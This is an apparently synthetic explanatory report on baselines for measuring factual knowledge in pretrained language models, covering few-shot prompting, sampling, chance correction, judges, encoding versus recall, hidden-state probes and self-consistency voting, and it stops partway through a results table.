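# Baselines for measuring factual knowledge in pretrained language models

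## The parts of a factual knowledge measurement

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. It learns to do this from books, encyclopedias and web pages, and it picks up facts along the way, so many models can name the author of a novel or the capital of a country without consulting a document. It is harder to tell how many facts a given model has learned. Researchers have methods for reading facts from a network's internal states, but Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, regard the reliability of these methods as an open question. They instead define factual knowledge by behaviour, as the ability to answer short questions correctly without external tools. An evaluator using this definition sets questions, collects the model's answers and marks them.

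The resulting percentage depends on the model, but also on the wording of the prompt, how the evaluator gets answers from the model, and the rule for marking them. Evaluators therefore compare it with baselines, which are simple measurements that serve as reference points.

### Pretrained and post-trained models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model goes through a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, −log p(w), where w is the token that actually came next and p(w) is the probability the model gave it. To show how a model learns facts this way, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses a sentence stating that the author of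 *A Room of One's Own* is Virginia Woolf. Giving "Virginia" a higher probability at that point lowers the loss, so training adjusts the parameters to favour the correct name. A model that has had only this training is called a pretrained model, or base model.

The chatbots that most people use are post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason before answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the methods into three groups. Instruction fine-tuning continues next-token training on requests paired with suitable responses, and mostly teaches format. Preference fine-tuning uses people's comparisons between responses to train the model towards the ones they prefer, and largely affects style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt tasks whose results a program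 can check, such as mathematics problems, and rewards correct results.

Lambert compares a pretrained and a post-trained model on one prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continued with George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. The post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both outputs contain the right answer, but an evaluator would have to extract it from the first.

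### Prompting a pretrained model

A pretrained model continues a question as it would any other text. On the web, the text after a question may be an answer, another question or an advertisement, so the model may not answer at all. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a creative solution to an overworked student's problem, and the pretrained Gemma-3-12B continues with a remark about partial credit, as if the prompt were part of an assignment sheet.

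The usual remedy is few-shot prompting, in which the evaluator puts a few worked question-and-answer pairs before the real question. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) give their pretrained models five pairs from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Each question starts with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". The prompt ends with a sixth question, about which cartoon character has a friend called Captain Haddock, followed by a bare "A:". The most plausible continuation of this prompt is a short answer.

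The worked pairs leave the parameters untouched. According to Jurafsky and Martin, their main benefit is to show the task and the format of the output, and even pairs with wrong answers can help. This suits a test of knowledge, since the evaluator wants to bring out what pretraining left in the model without adding to it. (A different approach is to train the model further on question answering before testing it, but the thing under test is then no longer purely a pretrained model.)

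A few-shot prompt can also lead a pretrained model to keep writing past its answer. After answering the sixth question, the model sometimes continues the pattern with a seventh "Q:" and a new question. Many models have a special token that marks the end of a text, but a pretrained model may have had little training in producing it after a short answer. In the training pipeline that *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) examines, the model had no direct training to predict that token at all. Evaluators therefore cut the output off themselves. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) set stop sequences, which are strings of characters at which the software ends the generation. A line break is a common choice after short answers, but it works poorly for a model that writes out its reasoning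 first. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), it cut off one such model before any answer and reduced its score to zero.

### Sampling and temperature

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding method then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same answer every time. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so the answer can differ between runs.

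Temperature, written τ, controls how loaded the die is. If token i has score uᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens that have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The top token has a probability of 0.44 at τ = 1, 0.59 at τ = 0.5, and 0.95 at τ = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. Raising τ above 1 flattens the distribution, and at τ = 100 each token has a probability of about 0.25.

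Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable answer, because it chooses one token at a time. If two wrong names share a first name, their probabilities add up at the first step, so greedy decoding can choose that first name even when the correct name is the most probable single answer.

Sampling several times shows how the model's probability is spread over different answers. The plainest summary is single-sample accuracy, the average share of individually sampled answers that are correct. With N questions, n samples for each, and c_q correct samples for question q, it equals

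(1/N) Σ_q c_q/n.

An evaluator can also keep only the most common of the n answers, which is called self-consistency. Sampling settings vary widely. Calderon and colleagues draw eight responses per question at temperature 1, while Harmon and colleagues sample at temperature 0.6 and exclude the least probable tokens. Two accuracy figures can therefore differ because of decoding settings alone.

### Closed-book questions, answer formats and chance

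A closed-book question is a factual question that the model must answer from its parameters, with no document or search tool. The name comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the task to an exam for which the student has to memorise everything beforehand. In the open-book version, the system may consult an external source. In reading comprehension, which is easier still, the evaluator supplies a passage that contains the answer.

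Questions also differ in the form of the answer. A free answer is whatever text the model produces, and a person or a program has to judge whether it is right. A multiple-choice question offers k options and is very easy to mark, because the evaluator can read off the chosen letter or compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options. However, the model can guess, or it can recognise an answer that it might not have been able to produce.

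The chance level is the accuracy of pure guessing. With k equally likely options it is 1/k, or 25% for four. For free-form answers it is near zero, unless only a few replies are plausible, as with yes-or-no questions or questions whose answer is a month. A model's bias toward one answer letter can also distort a multiple-choice score, so Calderon and colleagues reorder the four options across their eight samples so that the right answer appears in each position exactly twice.

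Harmon and colleagues correct for guessing with a simple model in which the test-taker either knows the answer or picks uniformly among the k options. If a is the measured accuracy and K the share of questions to which the model knows the answer, then

a = K + (1 − K)/k, and so K = (ka − 1)/(k − 1).

An accuracy of 70% on four-option questions thus corresponds to K = 60%. The formula's weak point is that it assumes uniform guessing. A model that can rule out two options and then guesses between the other two is right half the time, and the formula counts some of those correct guesses as full knowledge.

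### Two steps and one invented question

Every measurement of factual knowledge has two steps. The evaluator first gets an answer from the model, which researchers call elicitation, and then judges whether the answer is correct. The prompt, stop sequences and temperature are part of elicitation. Judging requires either a reference answer, which the test set records as correct, or some other basis for deciding.

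In an invented example, the question is "Who designed the lighthouse at Verrin?" and the reference answer is Ilse Marand. The fact appeared many times in the model's pretraining text. With a good few-shot prompt, eight of ten sampled answers are Marand and two are another architect. A judge who makes no mistakes marks eight answers correct, so the score is 80%.

Now the evaluator removes the worked pairs and sends only the question. In five of the eight samples that would have named Marand, the model writes more quiz questions about lighthouses instead of answering. Three correct answers remain, so the score is 30%.

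Next, the evaluator restores the worked pairs but replaces the judge with a program that accepts only the exact string "Ilse Marand". The program rejects five of the eight correct answers because they read "Marand" or "the architect Ilse Marand", so the score is again 30%.

The parameters were identical in all three runs, so the model had the same knowledge of the lighthouse each time. If the judge accepts no wrong answers, the score is the share of samples that are correct multiplied by the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The second run's score is 0.3 × 1 and the third's is 0.8 × 0.375. Both equal 0.3, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the model gave mostly wrong answers or the judge rejected correct ones.

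Errors can also inflate the score. A judge who accepted the other architect's name would report 100%, and a worked pair that mentioned Marand would reveal the answer.

The ambiguity matters most when an evaluator compares two versions of a model. Harmon and colleagues count the questions that a model answers correctly before post-training and wrongly afterwards. They warn that these errors may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that the model still has.

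### Floors and ceilings

A floor baseline is the score possible without the knowledge being tested, and a ceiling baseline is the score possible with full information. For multiple-choice questions, the obvious floor is the score expected from random guessing. For free answers, it might be the score of a program that gives the same popular answer to every question.

One ceiling for a closed-book test is the same model's score on the same questions with the answer passage in the prompt, a comparison that *NanoKnow* (2026) makes. If that score is below 100%, the remaining errors must come from problems such as poor reading, a badly built prompt, a faulty question or a strict judge, rather than from missing facts. The ceiling also depends on which passage is used. *NanoKnow* likens a passage from the pretraining text to a textbook, and the passage that came with the question to an answer booklet.

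Given a floor f and a ceiling c, an evaluator can restate an accuracy a as the share of the available range that it covers, (a − f)/(c − f). The guessing correction above is the special case where f = 1/k and c = 1. A score of 60% is strong if the floor is 25% and the ceiling is 65%, but weak if a program with no access to the facts reaches 55%.

### The two jobs of a judge

The literature uses the word "judge" for two jobs, either of which a person or a model can do.

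In the first, the judge answers the question, usually by choosing among candidate answers, and the result is the judge's accuracy. Such experiments typically compare a naive judge, who does not see the source text and serves as the floor, with an expert judge, who does see it and serves as the ceiling.

In the second, the judge grades another model's answer. Thakur and colleagues call the model under test the "exam-taker". Their judges receive the question, the reference answers and the exam-taker's response, and must reply with the single word "correct" or "incorrect". The aim is usually to measure the exam-taker's accuracy, and the judge's mistakes affect that measurement. The exam-taker can be a pretrained model even when, as in their study, every judge is post-trained.

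A judge that is 80% accurate at answering questions gets four in five right. If it is 80% accurate at grading, one in five of its verdicts is wrong, so the exam-taker's true score could be well above or below the reported one.

The section "Naive and expert judges on questions about a text" covers judges who answer the questions themselves. "Grading answers against a reference answer", "Judging free answers with and without the source" and "How a judge's errors change the measured accuracy" cover judges who grade answers. The sections on what it means to know a fact and on self-consistency sampling also depend on grading, because a judge has to mark the sampled answers. The closing section, on what the baselines can establish, covers both kinds of judge.

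## What it means for a model to know a fact

The rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model may correctly answer where Oasis first played but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues use this pair of questions to illustrate the reversal curse, in which a model that learned a statement in one direction cannot answer a question in the other. An accuracy score would count one right answer and one wrong one, which is not enough to determine whether the model knows the fact.

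Researchers have defined knowing a fact in several ways. The same model counts as knowing 66% of the facts in one test set under one of the definitions below, and 30% under another.

### One correct answer

Under the loosest definition, a model knows a fact if it produces the right answer once. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that gives the same wrong venue for Oasis's first show in all eight samples. When it reasons before answering, two of eight samples are right. By the loosest definition the model now knows the fact, but an evaluator who drew a single sample would probably conclude that it doesn't.

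If a model counts as knowing a fact when at least one of several sampled answers is right, it can easily pass by luck when only a few answers are plausible. For example, a model that guesses uniformly among the twelve months is right about 8% of the time on one sample, but its chance of at least one right answer in eight samples is 1 − (11/12)⁸, or about 50%. Requiring the right answer in most samples rules out most lucky guesses, but the result still depends on one wording of one question.

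### Fill-in-the-blank probes and paraphrases

Early tests used statements with a gap instead of questions. The LAMA benchmark of 2019 turned database entries into sentences with one missing word, and counted a fact as known if the model's top prediction for that word was correct. This format suited models such as BERT, which are pretrained to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. The rest of this report covers models that predict the next token instead.

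LAMA had one sentence pattern for each relation, such as a person's place of birth. In 2021, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested whether a model's answers stay the same when the wording changes, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. Their resource, ParaRel, has 328 patterns for 38 relations. For instance, a model should give the same network when it completes "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on". The test limited the model's predictions to a list of possible answers for each relation, since a model might otherwise fill the gap with a sensible word like "tv" instead of a network.

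BERT-large gave the right answer for 48.1% of the facts with the original LAMA pattern, 65.7% with at least one pattern, and only 29.5% with every pattern. Testing a single wording therefore missed some facts that the model could produce, and counted others that it got wrong under another wording.

Giving the same answer to every paraphrase of a question is not enough to show that a model knows a fact. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation, and it is perfectly consistent and right 23.1% of the time. KaRR, a measure from 2023, adjusts for popular answers by dividing the probability of the right answer when the prompt specifies both the subject and the relation by its probability when one of them is missing. An answer that is likely in either case earns little credit.

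Later work used far more wordings. In *What Matters in Learning Facts in Language Models?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) wrote and generated 4,100 patterns for 41 relations and tested newer models, including Llama3-8B. With an instruction but no worked examples, Llama3-8B averaged 34% accuracy. Four examples from random relations raised this to 52%, and four with the same relation and pattern as the test item raised it to 73%. Much of the improvement probably comes from format, because the share of one-word outputs, which the instruction required, rose from 16% to 92%.

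They also counted a fact as present if any of its prompts led to the right answer, which gave 88% without examples and 86% with the four matched examples. The examples more than doubled the average but barely changed this "any prompt" figure, which suggests that they mainly made facts the model already had easier to retrieve. The "any prompt" figure is generous, though, because around a hundred patterns per relation give a model many chances to hit a common answer by luck, and the marking accepted any output that contained the right word.

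### Confidence as part of knowing

All these definitions give a yes or no for each fact, but a model can pick the right answer by a small margin or with near certainty. Some researchers ask whether a model's confidence is a reliable guide to its correctness. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which the model assigns 80% confidence are right.

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) measured this for 21 next-token models and 8 BERT-style models. Several of the next-token models had no instruction tuning, so the results are directly relevant to pretrained models. Each test item is a sentence with a list of candidate endings, which give full sentences such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". The researchers computed the probability of each full sentence and rescaled the probabilities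 to add up to 1 across the candidates. They took the most probable candidate as the model's answer and its rescaled probability as the model's confidence.

Most models were overconfident. OPT-6.7b, a pretrained model, was right on 42.8% of items. When its answers under one wording were sorted by confidence into 20 equally large groups, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 15 percentage points across the groups. Averaging confidence over five wordings, and counting a wording as zero if it led to a different answer, reduced the gap to 2.4 points. For example, if three wordings favour Afghanistan with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two favour Iran, the averaged confidence in Afghanistan is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/5 = 0.48.

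The share of wordings that agree, which is 0.6 in this example, did much worse than the averaged confidence. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.191 for OPT-6.7b, against 0.110 for the averaged confidence. Always giving 50% confidence would score 0.25. A model can give the same wrong answer to every wording, so agreement alone overstates what it knows.

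These figures apply to a fixed list of candidates. Kissling and colleagues found that the length of the list changes the calibration, and they do not expect the error values to transfer directly to settings without predefined options.

### Encoding and recall in WikiProfile

None of these tests isolates another failure, in which a model can have a fact stored in its parameters but produce it only when the prompt resembles the training text that contained it. WikiProfile, a benchmark by Calderon and colleagues, separates encoding (whether the model has stored the fact) from recall (whether it can produce the fact when a question calls for it).

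The benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each. One fact is about the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model receives the article's text before Paterson's name and has to continue it. In the other, it receives the same passage with a question about the bassist in place of the last sentence. The passages have a median length of 100 words and never contain the answer.

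Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two direct questions, worded differently, ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with them. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

For every question, each of 13 models produced eight samples without thinking and eight with it. "Thinking" here means any reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, whether because of its training or because the prompt asks for it. A model grader then labelled the samples. The question grade is

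g = correct / (correct + incorrect).

The grade g excludes answers that are only partly correct or that the grader cannot assess. If three of the eight samples are correct, one is incorrect and four are excluded, then g = 3/4. A model passes a question if g is above 0.5, which takes at least five correct answers when none are excluded.

A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. One pass is enough for encoding because producing the fact in a context that resembles the source is evidence that the model stored it, while a failure may only mean that the model continued the passage in another reasonable way. Knowledge requires all four passes because, as Calderon and colleagues define it, a model that knows a fact should be able to recall it when the question's wording or direction changes. They always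 test encoding without letting the model think first, because a model that reasons could work out an answer it had never stored.

In the Oasis example, a model that can complete the Wikipedia sentence about the band's first gig encodes the fact. But if it cannot identify which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, it does not know the fact, even if it reliably answers where Oasis first played.

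The table gives the results for four models, as percentages of all facts. In each row, the last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemma3-27b | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
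| Gemma3-1b | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The strongest models encode 95–98% of the facts. But without thinking, they fail to recall 25–33% of them, according to the paper's introduction (the results section has 26–34%). The smallest model mostly lacks the facts. Larger Gemma models encode far more facts, but the share of facts that they encode and cannot recall also grows.

Thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model encodes but does not know directly, at least in models trained to think. For facts that a model does not encode, the share is 5–20%. This difference suggests that thinking mostly helps a model find a stored fact. The model could instead be inferring the answer, perhaps from knowing that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely because their questions don't need several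 steps, but they acknowledge that a model lacking the target fact may also lack the facts needed to infer it.

The 40–65% figure should not be applied to pretrained models. In the Gemma3 models above the smallest size, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, thinking made it more likely that at least one sample was correct but less likely that most were. Like them, a pretrained model has not been trained to think. The study's prompts also instructed models to give a short answer, which suits post-trained models. The passage-completion task transfers most easily because it closely matches what a model does in pretraining.

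Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge follows from the scoring rules. Suppose a model passes each question with probability 0.9, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It would pass at least one of two encoding questions 99% of the time and all four recall questions 66% of the time. These rates are similar to the results for the strongest models, even though the passage makes no difference in this example. Real results for questions about one fact are surely correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but the published percentages are not enough to determine by how much. Comparing the pass rate on one completion task with the pass rate on one direct question would give a cleaner estimate.

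The same caution applies to rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalls 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models usually store rare facts but struggle to recall them. This may well be right, but a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, while direct recall requires four out of four, so the encoding measure is bound to show smaller differences near the top of its range.

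Their 104 statistical tests showed no significant difference in success rate between questions close to the source text and more conversational ones. This need not contradict ParaRel, because a model's success rate can stay the same while its answers to individual facts change. That happens if a new wording makes the model miss some facts it previously got right and get as many others right. The newer models may also be less sensitive to wording than BERT was.

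### Recognising the answer

In WikiProfile, the difference between recognising an answer and producing it is clearest for reverse questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, and both reverse questions for 74%. In the multiple-choice versions, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four.

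Models that fail to name Oasis when asked freely which band first played at the Boardwalk can generally pick it from a list. If training on "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" had left no link from the venue back to the band, they should struggle with the list too. Their success suggests that the link exists and that models fail to use it when answering freely. This is stronger evidence for a recall problem than the gap between encoding and knowledge, because the pass rule is the same for both formats.

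But recognition can overstate what a model knows. The options for the direct question about Love and Money are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. Grant and Kerr were in Friends Again and, according to the question, the bassist joined three former members of that band. A model that knows who was in Friends Again can rule out two options without knowing who the bassist was. If it then guesses independently between the other two in each of eight samples, it gets at least five right 36% of the time, compared with 3% for a model with no information guessing among all four. Taking eight samples therefore guards well against blind guessing, but much less well against guessing after elimination.

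### Knowledge that never reaches the output

The remaining definition is based on the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes when the model processes a question and an answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) examines whether hidden states contain more information about the right answer than the model's outputs do.

They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question, a scoring method S assigns a number to every candidate answer, and the evaluator compares each correct candidate a with each incorrect candidate b:

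K = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(b)) / (number of all pairs).

The full definition averages K over all paraphrases of the question. K equals 1 if every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, which is called perfect knowledge.

S can be external, using only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, or internal, using the hidden states as well. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method achieves a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance variation would explain.

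One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the candidates by the probability that Gemma-2-9B would generate them put BMW first and ordered three of the eight pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each candidate was correct, and ranking by the probability of a "correct" verdict, ordered five pairs correctly. The internal method ordered all eight correctly.

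The internal method is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the positive example was the model's greedy answer, which was correct, and the negative example was a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature. They deliberately chose questions the model could answer, because with a mixture the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows the answer at all, instead of which answer is right. They trained one probe per layer and kept the one that did best on separate questions.

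They then tested three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 other questions. The candidate answers came from 1,000 samples and one greedy answer per question. In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe had a higher average K than the best of three external methods. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. At a 40% gap, an external K of 0.50 would correspond to an internal K of 0.70.

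For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates by hand. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong candidate. The share fell to 7.2% when the count included only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

Using the probe to choose among answers the model had produced raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Adding the missing reference answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. By any definition based on output, the model does not know these added answers.

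### Does the probe add knowledge, and would a better prompt do as well?

With this method, some of the measured knowledge may come from the trained probe rather than the language model. The probe was trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, whereas the external methods had no training.

To guard against the simplest form of this problem, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set. For relations in which the subject and the answer are the same type, such as marriage, they also made sure that no training subject was a test answer, or vice versa. A linear classifier cannot have learned who wrote a particular book if its training data contained neither the book nor a related question. Training on 1,000 questions also worked nearly as well as training on 2,000, which would be surprising if the classifier were learning facts from those questions.

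The probe could still have learned general patterns that help with ranking. Each correct answer in the training set matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong answers were sampled at temperature 2, which tends to produce stranger text. The probe might have learned to prefer tidy names in the dataset's style. The reference answers that the researchers added by hand always have that style, so this preference could inflate the 9% figure. Training the same probe on a network that had never seen the facts would help test this. Giving an external method the same labelled questions would also make the comparison fairer.

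Another reply is that the model has stored the fact, but the evaluator's prompt fails to elicit it. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may be recall that depends on context, so the right prompt would bring it out. Zhao and colleagues' results make this plausible, because a few examples in the prompt more than doubled Llama3-8B's average accuracy. *Inside-Out* does not rule this out either. Its definition covers all paraphrases of a question, but its experiments used one wording per question to save computation, and the researchers acknowledge that a carefully designed prompt might do significantly better.

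For the questions where the probe found an answer that 1,000 samples had missed, none of these studies tested whether the same model could complete the source passage that leads up to the answer. If it could, the fact would be encoded in WikiProfile's sense but hard to recall. If it couldn't, the case for knowledge that only the hidden states reveal would be much stronger, unless the probe was picking up something other than the fact. The current evidence supports the claim that models store more than a plain question elicits, but it gives weaker support to the claim that no prompt could elicit the rest.

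### Which baseline measures which kind of knowledge

The usual baselines each correspond to one of these definitions, at least roughly.

| Baseline | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | The average chance of a right answer under the wording used |
| Most common of several answers | Whether the right answer is the model's most frequent one under that wording |
| Coverage | Whether the right answer appears at least once in k samples |
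| Multiple-choice accuracy | Recognition, together with guessing and elimination |
| Completing the source passage | Encoding |
| Success on every wording and direction | Knowledge in WikiProfile's sense |
| Ranking by a trained probe | Information about the answer in the hidden states |

Scores in the first three rows depend on the prompt, so a low score is weak evidence that a pretrained model lacks a fact. Passage completion is better for finding out what the model stored during pretraining, if the evaluator has the source text and the passage does not give away the answer. But it is a poor test of whether the model could use the fact in other contexts.

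Every row of the table relies on some way of deciding which outputs are correct, so grading against a reference answer is not a separate definition of knowledge. The scores of naive and expert judges who answer the questions themselves measure what the pretrained model knows only if that model is the judge.

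## Self-consistency sampling

A model that answers the same question ten times may give several different answers, and the evaluator must choose one to score. Self-consistency picks the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for arithmetic and commonsense reasoning, mostly with pretrained models, and evaluators have since applied it to factual questions. Voting reliably finds a model's most frequent answer. Many researchers also treat a large winning share as a sign that the answer is right, but that inference is much less reliable.

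### The algorithm

Wang and colleagues used few-shot prompts whose worked examples contain a chain of thought, a few sentences of reasoning before the answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model the prompt and the question.
2. Sample m outputs at a temperature above zero. Wang and colleagues drew 40, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.
3. Extract the final answer aᵢ from each output i and ignore the reasoning. Their worked examples end with "The answer is" and the answer, so a program can read off whatever follows those words.
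4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In symbols, the method returns

argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if the i-th answer is a, and 0 otherwise. The literature calls this a majority vote, although the winner only needs more votes than any other answer and can have fewer than half. (The same vote works for a naive judge's repeated choices or a grader's repeated verdicts.)

One of Wang and colleagues' examples asks whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US city called Albany. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B answered yes, but two sampled outputs correctly named Albany, New York. One of these gave the two cities' populations as about 88,000 and 95,000, which Wang and colleagues note are not exactly right. Such mistakes don't affect the vote, which counts only final answers, so a correct result does not show that the model knew the supporting facts.

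### Grouping free answers by meaning

The condition aᵢ = a is easy to check for numbers and option letters. Wang and colleagues restrict their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and suggest it could extend to free text with a good test of whether two answers agree.

Suppose ten samples for the Verrin lighthouse question contain "Ilse Marand" three times, "Marand" twice, "the architect Ilse Marand" once and "Oskar Dell" four times. A program that compares exact strings would return Oskar Dell, by four votes to three. Grouping the answers by meaning gives Marand six votes.

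Researchers often group answers by mutual entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "At the Boardwalk in Manchester" entails "in Manchester", but the reverse does not hold, so the two answers would go into different groups. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained entailment model to compare all 120 pairs of the 16 answers to each question.

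A prompted language model can also make the comparison. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) prompts a judge model to decide whether two responses name the same person, group, organisation or place, and to ignore factual correctness. This is similar to grading, except that the judge compares two sampled answers with each other instead of one with a reference answer.

Longer responses contain several facts, and the samples may agree on only some of them. *Integrative Decoding* (2024) scores a response with n facts against k other samples by

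SC = (1/kn) Σᵢ Σⱼ consistency(sᵢ, rⱼ),

where the consistency term records whether sample rⱼ supports fact sᵢ, according to GPT-4-turbo. If all four of the other samples support a response's first fact and only one supports its second, the score is 5/8, or 0.625. The average hides the fact that the second claim has almost no support.

A judge that merges different answers makes the model look more consistent than it is. For example, if Ilse Marand had a brother who was also an architect, the answer "Marand" could refer to either of them. A judge that separates equivalent answers makes the model look less consistent and can change which answer wins, as with Oskar Dell. Someone still has to decide whether the winning answer is correct.

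### How voting differs from the other measures

Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Many papers call it pass@k. If the right answer to a question has probability p on each sample, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Two questions show how the measures can differ. The model answers each correctly with probability 0.4. For question A, three wrong answers have a probability of 0.2 each. For question B, a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.6. The table assumes that each answer is one token long and that ties are broken at random.

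| Measure | Question A: three wrong answers | Question B: one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Greedy decoding | Right | Wrong |
| Vote over 10 samples | Right 62% of the time | Right 27% of the time |
| Vote over 100 samples | Right 99% of the time | Right 2% of the time |
| Coverage at 10 samples | 99.4% | 99.4% |

As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the most probable answer. On a test with equal numbers of A and B questions, voting over many samples would score 50%, compared with a single-sample accuracy of 40%. If more than 60% of the questions were like B, voting would score below 40%. Voting can therefore be more or less accurate than a single sample.

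Coverage is the same for both questions because wrong answers don't affect it. It is an upper limit for any method that selects from the sampled answers, but only a method that always picks the right answer when it is among the samples would reach that limit. Luck can also inflate coverage when few answers are possible, as with the guesses among twelve months.

In the table, greedy decoding gives the same result as a vote over very many samples. This is roughly expected when a model answers in a word or two without reasoning first, because both methods tend to select the most probable answer. They differ when the right answer has several wordings, whose votes the evaluator can add together, or when several wrong names share a first token. They also differ when the model reasons before answering, because greedy decoding follows one chain of reasoning and the vote combines answers from many.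 An evaluator who reports that voting helped should therefore state whether the comparison was with greedy decoding or with the average sample.

For one-token answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The right answer's probability rises to 57% for question A and falls to 31% for question B. The result of a large vote stays the same because the most probable answer doesn't change.

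### What voting adds on factual questions

The best-known gains from voting are in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Wang and colleagues raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with voting. They reason that several lines of reasoning usually lead to a hard problem's one correct answer, while faulty ones are less likely to lead to the same wrong answer. This explanation does not obviously apply to a fact such as an architect's name, which a model either produces or does not.

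Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, argue that a model can also reach a fact by several routes, because its training text may state the fact in different places. For example, the opening of London Bridge by Queen Elizabeth II on 17 March 1973 could appear in an article about the bridge and in one about March 1973. In their method, the model first writes out a passage that it may remember from its training text, then uses that passage to answer the question. They sampled 20 passages per question, took one greedy answer from each and chose the final answer by vote.

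They tested four pretrained models and analysed the errors of two, UL2-20B and OPT-30B, on 1,024 TriviaQA questions. The analysis also has enough detail to work out single-sample accuracy and coverage. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | UL2-20B | OPT-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, without recitation | 48.7 | 45.9 |
| Average answer after one recitation | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| Vote over 20 recitations | 53.4 | 49.0 |
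| Coverage at 20 recitations | 73.2 | 69.1 |

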